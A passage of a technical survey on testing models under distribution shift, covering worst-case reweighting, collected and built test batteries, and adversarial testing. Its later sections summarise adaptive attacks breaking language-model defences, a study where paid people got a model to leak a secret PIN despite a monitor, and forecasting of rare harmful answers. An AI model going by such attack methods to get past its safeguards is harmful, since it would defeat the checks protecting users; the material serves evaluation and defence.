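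The joint set is again easy to evaluate, because the tester only averages the worst observed losses and needs no regression. With general f-divergences, though, larger sets require more data. For training with $k$ between 1 and 2, Duchi and Namkoong show that the error shrinks roughly like $n^{-(k-1)/k}$, which is the usual square-root rate at $k=2$ but only a cube-root rate at $k=1.5$. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* shows a similar weakness in measures of the smallest damaging shift, which become harder to estimate as the loss limit moves into the range of rare, extreme losses. Blanchet and colleagues found that their measure varied more from sample to sample when they allowed only reweighting.

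A less demanding use of broad methods is to help experts write the list. Gupta and Rothenhäusler propose computing a directional s-value for each variable, then collecting data on the ones that matter. For instance, an analyst predicting how well a New York job programme would work in Boston might find that the result is sensitive to age, look up the average age of job seekers in Boston, and reweight the New York data to match. Ranking variables one at a time would flag both A and B in the example above. But for the model that fails only when exactly one of two attributes is present, it would miss both, because neither changes the failure rate on its own.

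## The case for testing on shifts that have been collected or built

Whether the uncertainty set is narrow or broad, the tester computes how a model would do on a population nobody has observed. Many researchers would rather collect or build data that actually differ from the old test set, run the model on them, and count the errors. Testers usually test a model on several such shifts.

The main argument for a battery is that it needs fewer assumptions than reweighting old data. A collected test set comes with its own correct answers, so it also captures outcome shifts, and it can contain cases unlike any the tester already had.

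A 2026 contest shows how much those new cases can matter. PAN, a yearly series of text-analysis competitions, asked entrants to judge whether an AI system's written reasoning about a query was safe. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a classifier based on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model. The classifier's macro F1 (the F1-score averaged over the classes) was 0.834 on validation data but 0.448 on the organisers' test set, roughly what random guessing would get. The training examples were in a single language and ran to 40 steps or more, while the test examples averaged five steps and came in more than 15 languages, so reweighting single-language examples could not have produced such a test.

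Condrey also says that the system with the best validation score did worst on the test, but two of the four systems in his comparison scored lower, at 0.35 and 0.36. His final entry relied much less on training examples. It used a language model to judge whether the query was harmful, searched the reasoning for refusals in 22 languages, and combined the results with other models' votes. It scored 0.66 and came third of seven.

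Collecting correct answers is expensive, so several methods try to predict a model's accuracy on new data without them, for example from the model's confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares such methods. They fail on datasets whose groups differ by a strong spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that doesn't hold elsewhere. On single categories of a picture dataset, where no such link defines the groups, the predicted and true rankings correlated at 0.64 to 0.79 on average. A tester who suspects that a model relies on a spurious correlation therefore has good reason to pay for the correct answers.

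### Data from other places

The best-known collection of natural shifts is WILDS, a public benchmark from 2021 with ten datasets. Each one records where its cases came from: tissue slides by hospital, wildlife photographs by camera, product reviews by user, program code by repository. In most of them, the developer trains on some sources and tests on others. (The satellite images in the worst-case study by Li and colleagues are also part of WILDS.)

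In medicine, this practice is called external validation. Researchers test a finished model on patients from a hospital or country that contributed no data to its development. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) trained seven kinds of model on American cancer records and tested them on British records with the same variables. Performance on held-out American data differed from performance on the British patients by 26 percentage points on average, and by 17 points even for the model with the smallest gap.

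### Drift in the prompts of real users

Seegmiller and Preum collected a battery of shifts for language models, called LENS, in their study of chatbot requests. They divided about 479,000 English conversations by time, user group and place. They used 12 successive periods between April 2023 and May 2024, eight user groups based on how early people joined and how often they wrote, and nine places, including California, Moscow and Tokyo. This gave 192 settings in which the training and test prompts differ in one of these three respects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B on each of 27 training sets, for 81 models in total, and compared each with a model better matched to the test prompts, using 100 test prompts per setting.

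They measured the shift in four ways. MAUVE compares how two sets of prompts are distributed in a language model's internal representations, and a score of 1 means no difference. The Δ-score is the probability that a random new prompt is at least as typical of the old prompts as a random old one, so 0.5 means no shift. BLEU counts shared words and short phrases. Perplexity measures how badly a model tuned on the old prompts predicts the new ones, and it hardly distinguished real shifts from random samples.

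| What differs | Settings | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random samples) | 72 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | – | – | – |
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

For shifts over time, both the shift and the losses tended to grow with the gap between training and test. Using a larger model didn't help. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen lost slightly more often than the 7-billion one across time and user groups, and equally often across places. In a sample of 90 prompt pairs that Seegmiller and Preum read themselves, later prompts were longer and gave more formatting instructions, and heavy users often resubmitted the same template with small changes.

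Those templates make the losses of nearly 90% hard to trust. Exact duplicates were removed, but near copies could remain, so an opponent trained on the same group may have been trained on prompts almost identical to those in the test. The regional data seem to have a similar problem. Two of the sample prompts from Pennsylvania are requests for scripts about college sports, which suggests that a few busy users may account for much of a region's data. The table also has no contest between two models trained on different random samples, which would show how often a model loses without a shift. The losses for shifts over time are more believable and much smaller. All of these results are for small models fine-tuned for a particular set of users, and a general-purpose chatbot may be affected much less.

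### Altered images

Building a shift is quicker than collecting one. A tester can add blur, noise or artificial fog to existing photographs, choose exactly how much, and keep the correct labels. However, success on altered photographs may not carry over to new real ones.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined this with 204 image classifiers in 213 test conditions. They call a shift natural if it relies only on unmodified images, and synthetic if somebody has modified images to test robustness. Comparing raw accuracy would have misled them, since a better classifier tends to do better everywhere. They therefore fitted a curve, $\beta$, to the results of ordinary models, which gives the accuracy to expect on the shifted images from a model's accuracy on the standard ones. A model's effective robustness is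 what it achieves beyond that:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

If ordinary models with 80% accuracy on standard images usually get 70% on shifted ones, a model that also gets 80% on standard images but 73% on shifted ones has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

Their main natural shift was ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers made by repeating the process used to collect ImageNet's test photographs. Among models outside the ordinary group, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated only 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. So a model's score on the built shifts was almost no help in predicting its effective robustness on this real one.

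Results varied more on other natural shifts. Models trained against adversarial attacks did better than expected on neighbouring video frames, by 6.7 and 4.9 points on two datasets. But that training had lowered their accuracy so much that, on average, they still did worse on those frames than comparable models without it. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts. The best model trained this way cut the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

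These classifiers date from 2020 or earlier, and later work has narrowed the finding. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* reports that training on data altered in ways designed for the task improved performance on natural shifts. On the WILDS tissue slides, the score at unfamiliar hospitals rose from 75.3% to 90.5%. The gains for wildlife photographs (33.3% to 36.5%) and bird calls (31.8% to 37.8%) were smaller. These results concern training, so they bear on testing only indirectly, but they suggest that a built shift is informative when it copies a real difference between sites. Building such a shift requires someone to know what that difference is. Taori and colleagues' earlier findings are compatible with this, since they rejected the average over many corruptions as a general measure but found some single corruptions much more predictive than others.

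### Synthetic patients

With tables of patient records, a tester can build whole new cases. van Breugel and colleagues train a generative model on the existing test set, choose new values for some variables, and let the generator fill in the rest of each record, including the outcome. In the notation used for expert-chosen shifts, the new cases follow

$$Q(W)\;P(\text{everything else}\mid W).$$

The tester can set $Q(W)$ by moving an average or a log-odds, or copy it from what is known about the destination.

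In the cancer study, they copied it from the British data. Their estimates for the seven models were off by 2.3 points on average and ranked the models correctly. Selecting American patients to match the British ones, without a generator, gave an error of 18 points. Three methods that used the complete British records, except for outcomes, were off by 20 to 25 points.

The generator learns from the same American patients, so it adds no information about Britain. It helps by smoothing over sparse parts of the data, where plain selection would rely on a handful of people, but the same smoothing could erase a small pocket of failures. The method also assumes that everything else depends on the chosen variables in the same way in both countries, which seems to have been nearly true here. van Breugel and colleagues warn that such assumptions need particular care when the shift is large. Because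 they knew the British distribution of those variables, their success is evidence that the method can estimate performance in a known population, but it doesn't test a search for the worst one.

### Tests that cannot expose a shortcut

Even real data from a new place can be the wrong test. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a 2025 news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model treated the tube as a sign of the disease.

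Suppose one model uses only the lung and is right 80% of the time everywhere. Another uses only the tube, which matches the diagnosis in 90% of the training images. At a second hospital, where the tube matches in 85% of images, the tube model is still more accurate, and a tester who relies on that hospital will recommend it. Only a hospital where the match falls below 80% would reveal the problem. If the model is used on patients before treatment, none of the sick ones will have a tube yet, and the tube model will miss them all.

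*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states the general condition that the misleading correlation must reverse in the new data or become weak enough. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) prove that where this condition holds, models with higher accuracy on the old data no longer reliably have higher accuracy on the new data. The pattern in which higher accuracy on one goes with higher accuracy on the other is called accuracy on the line, and Taori and colleagues found it almost perfectly on ImageNetV2. Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited still show this pattern, including several from WILDS, so they can't be used to test whether a model depends on shortcuts.

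*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared algorithms designed for unfamiliar data on seven datasets and found that careful ordinary training did as well as any of them. This may be because the datasets contained no harmful shortcuts, in which case algorithms designed to avoid shortcuts would have had no advantage.

Even in a toy problem, results can depend on the choice of test data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) uses handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label in some sets, with the correlation reversed in another. Standard algorithms did well on the former and very badly on the reversed set. When a second reversed set was added, the worst result came much closer to the typical one. *OoD Bench* (2022) reports something similar at a larger scale.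 Each group of benchmarks contains mostly one of two kinds of shift, and algorithms that do well on one kind show limitations on the other.

However, a test is "misspecified" only for a particular use. A hospital about to install a model wants to know how it will do on its own patients, and a sample of those patients is the right test whether or not the results fall on a line. The audit undermines the inference from "it passed on ten new datasets" to "it doesn't use shortcuts".

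Averages also hide some failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search widely used shifted test sets and find, across the benchmarks, subsets where the models that do better on the original data no longer do better. A search over enough subsets will always turn up a few that break a trend, so the strength of this evidence depends heavily on their report that the examples in each subset share a recognisable meaning. If they are right, a tester with a collected set of shifts still needs something like a worst-group search within it.

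### Robots and combined faults

*LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a benchmark for robot arms in simulation, shows that built shifts can test behavior that reweighted or collected data can't. To find out how a robot would react if someone moved a bowl halfway through a task, a tester has to move the bowl and watch. Old recordings can't show this, because what the robot sees next depends on what it has just done.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) contains 22 static shifts, which are in place before the robot starts, and 20 runtime shifts, which happen while it works. They include a displaced camera, delayed actions and reworded instructions. The 17 control policies tested completed between 64% and 98.5% of the unaltered tasks. Static shifts lowered each policy's average success rate by 25 to 42 percentage points, and runtime shifts lowered it by 17 to 33.

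The ranking changed too. FastWAM completed more of the unaltered tasks than π0.5 (97.8% against 93.3%) but fewer under runtime shifts (70.1% against 73.8%). Static tests also could not replace runtime tests. LingBot-VA succeeded in 57% of attempts when the place where it had to put the object had changed before the task, and in 29% when it changed during the task. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6% of attempts when the change came before the task and 61% when it came during the task.

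But the designers chose those 42 shifts and their strengths, and each result covers one shift at one strength. The most striking experiment combines two shifts. The table's fourth column gives the expected success rate if the two shifts caused failures independently.

| Policy | Changed task conditions | Changed surroundings | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 70% | 94% | 66% | 12.5% |
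| π0.5 | 70% | 93% | 65% | 12.5% |
| Anchor-Align | 73% | 87% | 63% | 10.0% |
| FastWAM | 80% | 91% | 73% | 9.2% |
| Cosmos Policy | 88% | 99% | 87% | 12.9% |

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* presents this as a sign that policies can be robust to single shifts without being robust to their combination. That may be so, but it is suspicious that five quite different policies all score close to one in eight when there are eight test tasks. Perhaps combining the shifts makes seven of the tasks practically impossible for any policy. Human reviewers checked 1,648 altered tasks for feasibility over six rounds, but each of those tasks contains only one shift.

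A list of single shifts leaves most possible shifts untested. Forty-two shifts form 861 pairs and 11,480 triples, before anyone varies their strength. A worst-case method searches a continuous range of shifts, including mixtures that nobody thought of, but only among recorded cases or within a formula. Each result from a list, though, is easy to understand and repeat, and doesn't depend on a fitted model of the losses.

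Developers can also train a model for a public test battery. After fine-tuning on a small number of demonstrations with five kinds of shift, π0.5 succeeded in 96% of attempts with an obstacle in its path, compared with 20% before. The fine-tuning had not included the test tasks, but it had included the same kinds of shift. A high score after such training is weak evidence about how a model will handle a shift outside the battery. A test set built from one model's mistakes becomes outdated in a different way. Taori and colleagues describe ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that one network had misclassified. Weaker models scored near chance on it, but among better models, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

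### Whether the next shift will resemble the last

The obvious objection to collected shifts is that they only cover changes that have already happened. A model may do well on data from five hospitals and fail at a sixth that uses a new scanner, or do well on last year's prompts and fail when people start to use chatbots for something else. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that other shifts would remain a concern even if somebody solved all the ones they studied.

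Defenders can reply that past shifts are the only ones known to be realistic. A worst-case search can return a hospital that tests only healthy patients, but the British cancer patients are real. Past drift is also some guide to future drift, at least over short periods. In LENS, the losses grew fairly steadily with the age of the training data. This reply covers only collected shifts, because a built shift that nobody has checked can be as unrealistic as anything a worst-case search returns.

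The reply is strongest when the model fails. A serious drop in performance at a real hospital proves that such drops occur, without relying on modelling assumptions. Passing proves much less, because the number of hospitals tested matters more than the number of patients. If a developer tests a model at ten randomly chosen hospitals, with thousands of patients at each, and sees no serious drop, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of such hospitals would cause one. Lowering that figure to 5% takes 59 hospitals without a failure. Even then, the guarantee applies only to hospitals like those in the sample, at the time of sampling.

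## The case that attackers will leave the listed shifts

Most of the shifts discussed so far, such as a hospital buying a new scanner, have nothing to do with the model's weaknesses. An attacker looks for those weaknesses directly, by trying an input, seeing how the model responds, and trying a better one. The attacker isn't limited to a list of variables or to inputs that make up some minimum share of the traffic. People who favour adversarial search conclude that testers have to search in the same way, and that a good worst-case figure over named variables is little reassurance about a system that somebody wants to break.

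### What a minimum share leaves out

The language model in the earlier example fails on 20 of 1,000 requests. At a share of 20%, no group can have a failure rate above 10%, the average loss divided by the share. But an attacker can pick one of the 20 failing requests and send it all day, and the failure rate on the attacker's own requests is then 100%. If $A$ is the set of inputs the attacker is able to send, the two risks are

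$$R_\alpha=\sup_{Q\,:\,dQ/dP\,\le\,1/\alpha}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell],\qquad\qquad R_{\text{attack}}=\sup_{x\in A}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x].$$

On the left is an average over a group of some minimum size. On the right is the expected loss on a single input.

Lowering the share doesn't make the test cover everything an attacker can do. With language as the only chosen variable, the worst-case failure rate stays at 6% however small the share, while the attacker can still choose among the requests within each language. A tester who puts all the inputs in $W$ and lets the share shrink towards zero reaches only the worst input in the test data, but $A$ also contains inputs that nobody has recorded. If the model passes all 1,000 tests, every reweighting of them gives a failure rate of zero, yet somebody may still find a failing input in an afternoon.

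An attack can have little effect on the failure rate averaged over all traffic. Suppose attackers send one request in 1,000 and always succeed by repeating known failures. The overall failure rate rises from 2% to 2.1%, and no request becomes more than about 5% more common. A set that lets everything shift at a share of 20% easily includes this change. Averaging over all traffic is sensible when harms add up, as wrong diagnoses do, but it is a poor measure when the attacker needs a password or dangerous instructions only once.

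Attackers who write in English may also raise the failure rate within English without changing the mix of languages. A test that varies only the language mix keeps that rate fixed at 1%.

### One success in 10,000 tries

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n\approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

For a model that gives way once in 10,000 tries, this comes to:

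| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

A developer who tests this model on 1,000 cases will see no failure about 90% of the time. An attacker can automate 10,000 tries with little effort. To keep the attacker's chance of success below 5%, the developer would have to stop the attempts after about 500, but an attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts.

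Real tries aren't independent. Suppose that only one forbidden request in 100 ever works, and that it works 1% of the time, so the average is still one success in 10,000 tries. An attacker who needs the answer to one particular request has at most a 1% chance, however often they try, because there is a 99% chance that the request never works. An attacker who will accept any forbidden answer, and picks a new request at random each time, still has a 63% chance after 10,000 tries. Attackers who learn from their failures should do better than either.

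### What a realistic attacker may send

In 2018, most research on attacks against machine-learning models concerned photographs with changes too small for a person to notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers would have to be so subtle. They sorted attackers by what they are free to send:

| What the attacker may send | Example |
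|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can detect | No convincing example found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Anything that looks or sounds innocent | A recording that gives commands to a voice assistant |
| Anything with a certain content | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | A stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition |

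Viewers of a pirated boxing match don't mind odd cropping or a border around the picture, so the pirate can make large, obvious changes. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign doesn't need to design a subtle sticker pattern, because knocking the sign over is easier and always works.

The usual measure of robustness gives the attacker less freedom than this. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, a 2022 paper, writes it as

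$$L_N(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)}\ell\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big],$$

where $N(x)$ contains the inputs that an attacker may substitute for $x$. The maximum covers only the substitutes, and the expectation still averages over starting points that the attacker didn't choose. Gilmer and colleagues therefore suggest checking a defence against what they call the test set attack, in which the attacker alters nothing and simply waits for a case the model already gets wrong. It works on any model whose error rate isn't zero. Many defences of the time raised the ordinary error rate and so made this attack easier. A very low error rate may not be enough either. In earlier work on a synthetic dataset, Gilmer and others had found that a powerful adversary could reliably find errors even when the model erred on fewer than one case in 100 million.

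Gilmer and colleagues also consider whether attackers choose their method before or after seeing the model. If they choose it before, their inputs follow a fixed distribution. The defender can collect samples from it, much as a tester collects data from another hospital, and train the model on them. If the attackers adapt their method to the model, there is no fixed distribution to sample, and last year's attacks may have little in common with next year's.

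### Attacks missing from the list

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019, rewritten in 2023 with newer models), Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether a model prepared for one kind of attack also resists others. The benchmark distorts photographs in eight ways, including artificial snow, warping, pixelation and patterns like wood grain. For each photograph, a search with full access to the model's internals adjusts the distortion to make the model fail. The rules forbid developers to train on these attacks, and a study with human viewers checked that people could still recognise the pictures.

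The table compares accuracy on the eight attacks with accuracy on a small change to every pixel, the attack most researchers trained and tested against at the time.

| Model | Unaltered photographs | Small pixel changes | Average over the eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained against small pixel changes | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
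| ConvNeXt-base, trained against small pixel changes | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2, ordinary training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Preparing for the listed attack also helped with the others, raising ResNet-50's average on them from 1.6% to 10.0%. But the score on the listed attack was a bad way to choose between models. ConvNeXt-base scored far higher than DINOv2 on the listed attack, which makes small pixel changes, but lower on the unforeseen attacks.

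In an earlier version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, training against larger and larger pixel changes kept improving robustness to pixel changes, but past a certain point it reduced robustness to the more varied attacks. A developer who tested only on pixel changes would have seen steady progress and missed the decline. Adding a second listed attack to the training doubled the compute required but raised the average robustness score only from 50.7 to 50.9, far below the best scores against single attacks, which were all above 80.

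The search matters as much as the kind of distortion. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the distortions did only moderate damage before the search adjusted them, and a great deal afterwards. Tests with randomly generated snow would have missed most of that damage.

These are image models from 2023 or earlier, and few real attackers have full access to a model's internals. Researchers also chose the eight attacks, so a good score on them is little evidence of robustness to attacks outside the list. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* describes the general situation, in which the developer prepares for a set of allowed inputs $S$ and the real attacker can use a strictly larger set $T$. The maximum over $T$ can't be lower than the maximum over $S$, and tests confined to $S$ can't show how much higher it is.

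### Fixed and adaptive tests of language models

Many developers test language models on a fixed collection of attacks, often ones that worked on earlier models. In an adaptive test, people or programs attack the new model itself and revise their methods as they go. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences adaptively, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) likewise concludes that fixed tests of single exchanges substantially overestimate robustness. It adds that the choice of judge, the person or model that decides whether an attack worked, can reverse the conclusion about a defence.

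OpenAI has published results of both kinds for one model. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini, a small language model, to prioritize instructions from the system, then the developer, then the user, and lastly text returned by outside tools. During training, another model kept writing new attacks against the current version. After training, GPT-5-Mini resisted 100% of a fixed internal collection of malicious instructions hidden in tool results, up from 44%.

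Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to make the model break simple rules, such as keeping a PIN secret, across 19 types of task. For most combinations of task type and model version, the people who succeeded shared a $510 bounty. One version had a monitor, a second instance of the same model that checked each answer for violations.

| Version | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks with a success | Success rate per attempt |
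|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The training worked, but people still broke a model that had a perfect score on a fixed test. The two tests used different tasks, so the difference between 100% and 88.3% doesn't measure how much a fixed test overstates robustness. The result does show that a developer can stop finding failures on a fixed test long before attackers stop finding them.

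The repeated-tries formula doesn't fit these figures well. If the 52 attempts had been independent, each with a 0.4% chance of success, about 19% of the tasks would have had at least one success. Only 11.7% did, so the successes must have clustered on certain tasks or among certain people.

Since there were only 19 types, a "task" in the table is probably one person's work on one type. Guo and colleagues assigned 17 people to most combinations. If each person had an independent 11.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. Their chances surely weren't independent, because some types were harder than others. Still, a developer who wants to know whether anyone can break a rule should expect a figure well above 11.7%.

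Fixed tests might also have led the developer to drop a useful safeguard. On those tests, adding safeguards to the trained model improved robustness slightly but reduced capability more, and some safeguards made the model less robust. In the adaptive test, the monitor reduced the number of tasks with a successful attack from 31 to 19. That difference could be due to chance, but a second experiment also suggests that the monitor helps. Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the defended one. The attacker's success rate rose gradually during training, and much more slowly with the monitor in place.

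### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Adaptive testing shows that a failure is possible. A developer may also want to know whether a failure that never appeared in 1,000 test queries will appear in the first 100,000 real ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting this.

An ordinary test records whether the model's answer to a query was harmful. Jones and colleagues measure how likely a harmful answer is, which they call the query's elicitation probability, $p_i$. A model that refuses a request nearly every time may still comply once in 1,000 samples, and a pass-or-fail result hides this. If the model answers each of $n$ queries once, the probability of at least one harmful answer is

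$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

This is the repeated-tries formula with a separate probability for each query. The queries with the highest $p_i$ usually account for much of the risk, and a small test set may not contain them. The method therefore estimates how the highest values grow with the number of queries:

1. Estimate $p_i$ for each test query.
2. Convert it into a score, $\psi_i=-\log(-\log p_i)$, which is higher for more dangerous queries.
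3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score above each one, $\log P(\text{score}>\psi)=a\psi+b$.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, and convert that score back into a probability.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose the elicitation probability is 0.1% for the most dangerous query in 100 and 1% for the most dangerous in 1,000. The factor is then two-thirds, so the probability is 4.6% for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and 13% for the most dangerous in 100,000.

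Jones and colleagues tried this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Some errors were large enough that the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to a factor of about 50.

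Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that is quick to compute. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale word. In that experiment, forecasts of when some query would have an elicitation probability above one half were right 75% of the time.

The method accounts for the number of queries, but it assumes that test and real queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. A tester could combine it with a list of chosen variables by making a separate forecast for each language or topic, but each forecast would need its own hundred or more queries.

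### What defenders of named shifts can answer

Supporters of named shifts can point out that ordinary use may cause most of the harm. Suppose attackers send one request in 1,000 and succeed 5% of the time, and the model fails on 2% of ordinary requests. Ordinary failures then outnumber successful attacks by about 400 to 1, so attacks do more total harm only if a successful attack is more than about 400 times as harmful as an ordinary failure. This argument seems right for a sepsis model, which hardly anybody wants to fool. It is much weaker for a chatbot that can read its user's email or explain how to make a weapon, because one successful attack could easily do more harm than 400 unhelpful answers.

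A similar calculation can show whether a defence is worthwhile. If it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by $c$ points and raises accuracy under attack by $g$ points, it improves overall accuracy when attackers send more than $c/(c+g)$ of the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image models in which this break-even point was 7.1%, so the defence gained about 13 points under attack for every point it lost on ordinary inputs. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, thinks it is usually too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume they always are.

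Another answer, which is largely true, is that adversarial search produces examples, not rates. Nasr and colleagues state that they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was. Jones and colleagues note that an optimised search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can also miss failures by looking in the wrong place. A search that finds nothing therefore doesn't set an upper limit on the risk. Guo and colleagues do report rates, but these describe paid workers offered a particular bounty and might be quite different for a patient criminal.

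In a section of the 2018 paper that gives his own view, Goodfellow argues that an error matters if attackers can find it easily and repeat it, even if it almost never occurs by chance. A failure that ordinary users meet once in a billion requests is still serious if somebody can post it online for others to copy. A security team therefore needs an estimate of the effort each successful attack takes, rather than a failure rate in ordinary traffic. The attempts per task that Guo and colleagues counted are a rough version of that estimate.

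Experts can also list variables that attackers control, such as the language of a request, its length, the number of exchanges and the tools the model may use. A worst-case test over these variables is a low-effort way to decide where human testers should start attacking. If failures concentrate in long Swahili conversations, the testers should begin there. But the result gives no upper bound on an attacker's success, because an attacker can send only short English requests and keep rewording them.

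Tool access is different because the developer controls it. A chatbot with no tool for sending email can't send any, whatever prompt an attacker writes. Removing a tool rules out every outcome that depends on it, even if nobody foresees the attack. For security, a list of what attackers can't change is therefore probably more useful than a list of what they can.

Some attacks also have the same effect as an accident, so one named shift covers both. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing stop signs because the wind sometimes blows them over. A car that can cope with a missing sign can do so even if a vandal knocked it down.

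## Whether experts name the variables that matter

A hospital can test a model over changes in patients' ages and find no problem, yet the model can still fail at another site. The variable that differs there may be missing from the experts' list, or it may have the same value in every test case, so reweighting cannot vary it. Or the experts may have named the right inputs, but the relation between those inputs and the correct answer has changed. The computed worst case looks normal in all three situations, which is why Thams and colleagues warned that such figures can be too optimistic.

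### What a representation of text leaves out

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study missing variables in text. To compare two sets of texts, a statistical method must first turn each text into a list of numbers, called a representation. The part of a shift that shows up in those numbers is observable. The unobservable part has two sources. Some facts are not in the text, such as who wrote it or, in LENS, when the writer of a prompt joined the service. Other information is in the text, where a human reader would notice it, but is lost in the conversion to numbers.

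Their tester has texts with correct answers from the old source $P$, and texts without answers from the new source $Q$. Let $h$ be the representation of a text and $U$ everything relevant that it leaves out. A standard estimate of the loss on the new source is

$$L_s=\mathbb{E}_P\big[w_s(h)\,(\ell-\mu_s(h))\big]+\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\mu_s(h)\big],$$

where $\mu_s(h)$ is the loss predicted from $h$ and $w_s(h)=q(h)/p(h)$ is the density ratio. The last term averages the predicted losses over the new texts. The first uses actual losses on the old texts to correct the predictions. If the tester could also see $U$, the same formula with $\mu(h,U)$ and $w(h,U)$ would give the true loss, $L$. A few lines of algebra give the difference:

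$$L-L_s=\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\mu-\mu_s)(w-w_s)\big].$$

A missing variable therefore causes error only if it affects both the loss and how common the cases become. The estimate is too low when the cases that $U$ makes more common are ones where the model does worse than $h$ predicts.

Lin and colleagues bound this difference by a product of five terms, adapting a result from research on cause and effect. The worst case is then

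$$L_s+\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

| Term | Meaning | Known to the tester? |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, $\sigma^2=\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\mu_s)^2]$ | How badly $h$ predicts the losses | Yes |
| Overlap, $\nu^2=\mathbb{E}_P[w_s^2]$ | Size of the visible shift; 1 if there is none | Yes |
| $C_Y^2=\mathbb{E}_P[(\mu-\mu_s)^2]/\sigma^2$ | Fraction of the prediction error that $U$ would remove | No |
| $C_D^2=(\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]-\mathbb{E}_P[w_s^2])/\mathbb{E}_P[w_s^2]$ | How much $U$ adds to the variation in the weights | No |
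| $\rho$ | Correlation between $\mu-\mu_s$ and $w-w_s$ | No |

The paper defines $\rho$ as the squared correlation and adds the product to $L$. Both look like mistakes, because the bound holds only with the plain correlation and $L$ is the quantity the tester is trying to find. The bound assumes that, for given values of $h$ and $U$, the expected loss is the same in both sources. It also assumes that every kind of new case had some chance of appearing among the old ones.

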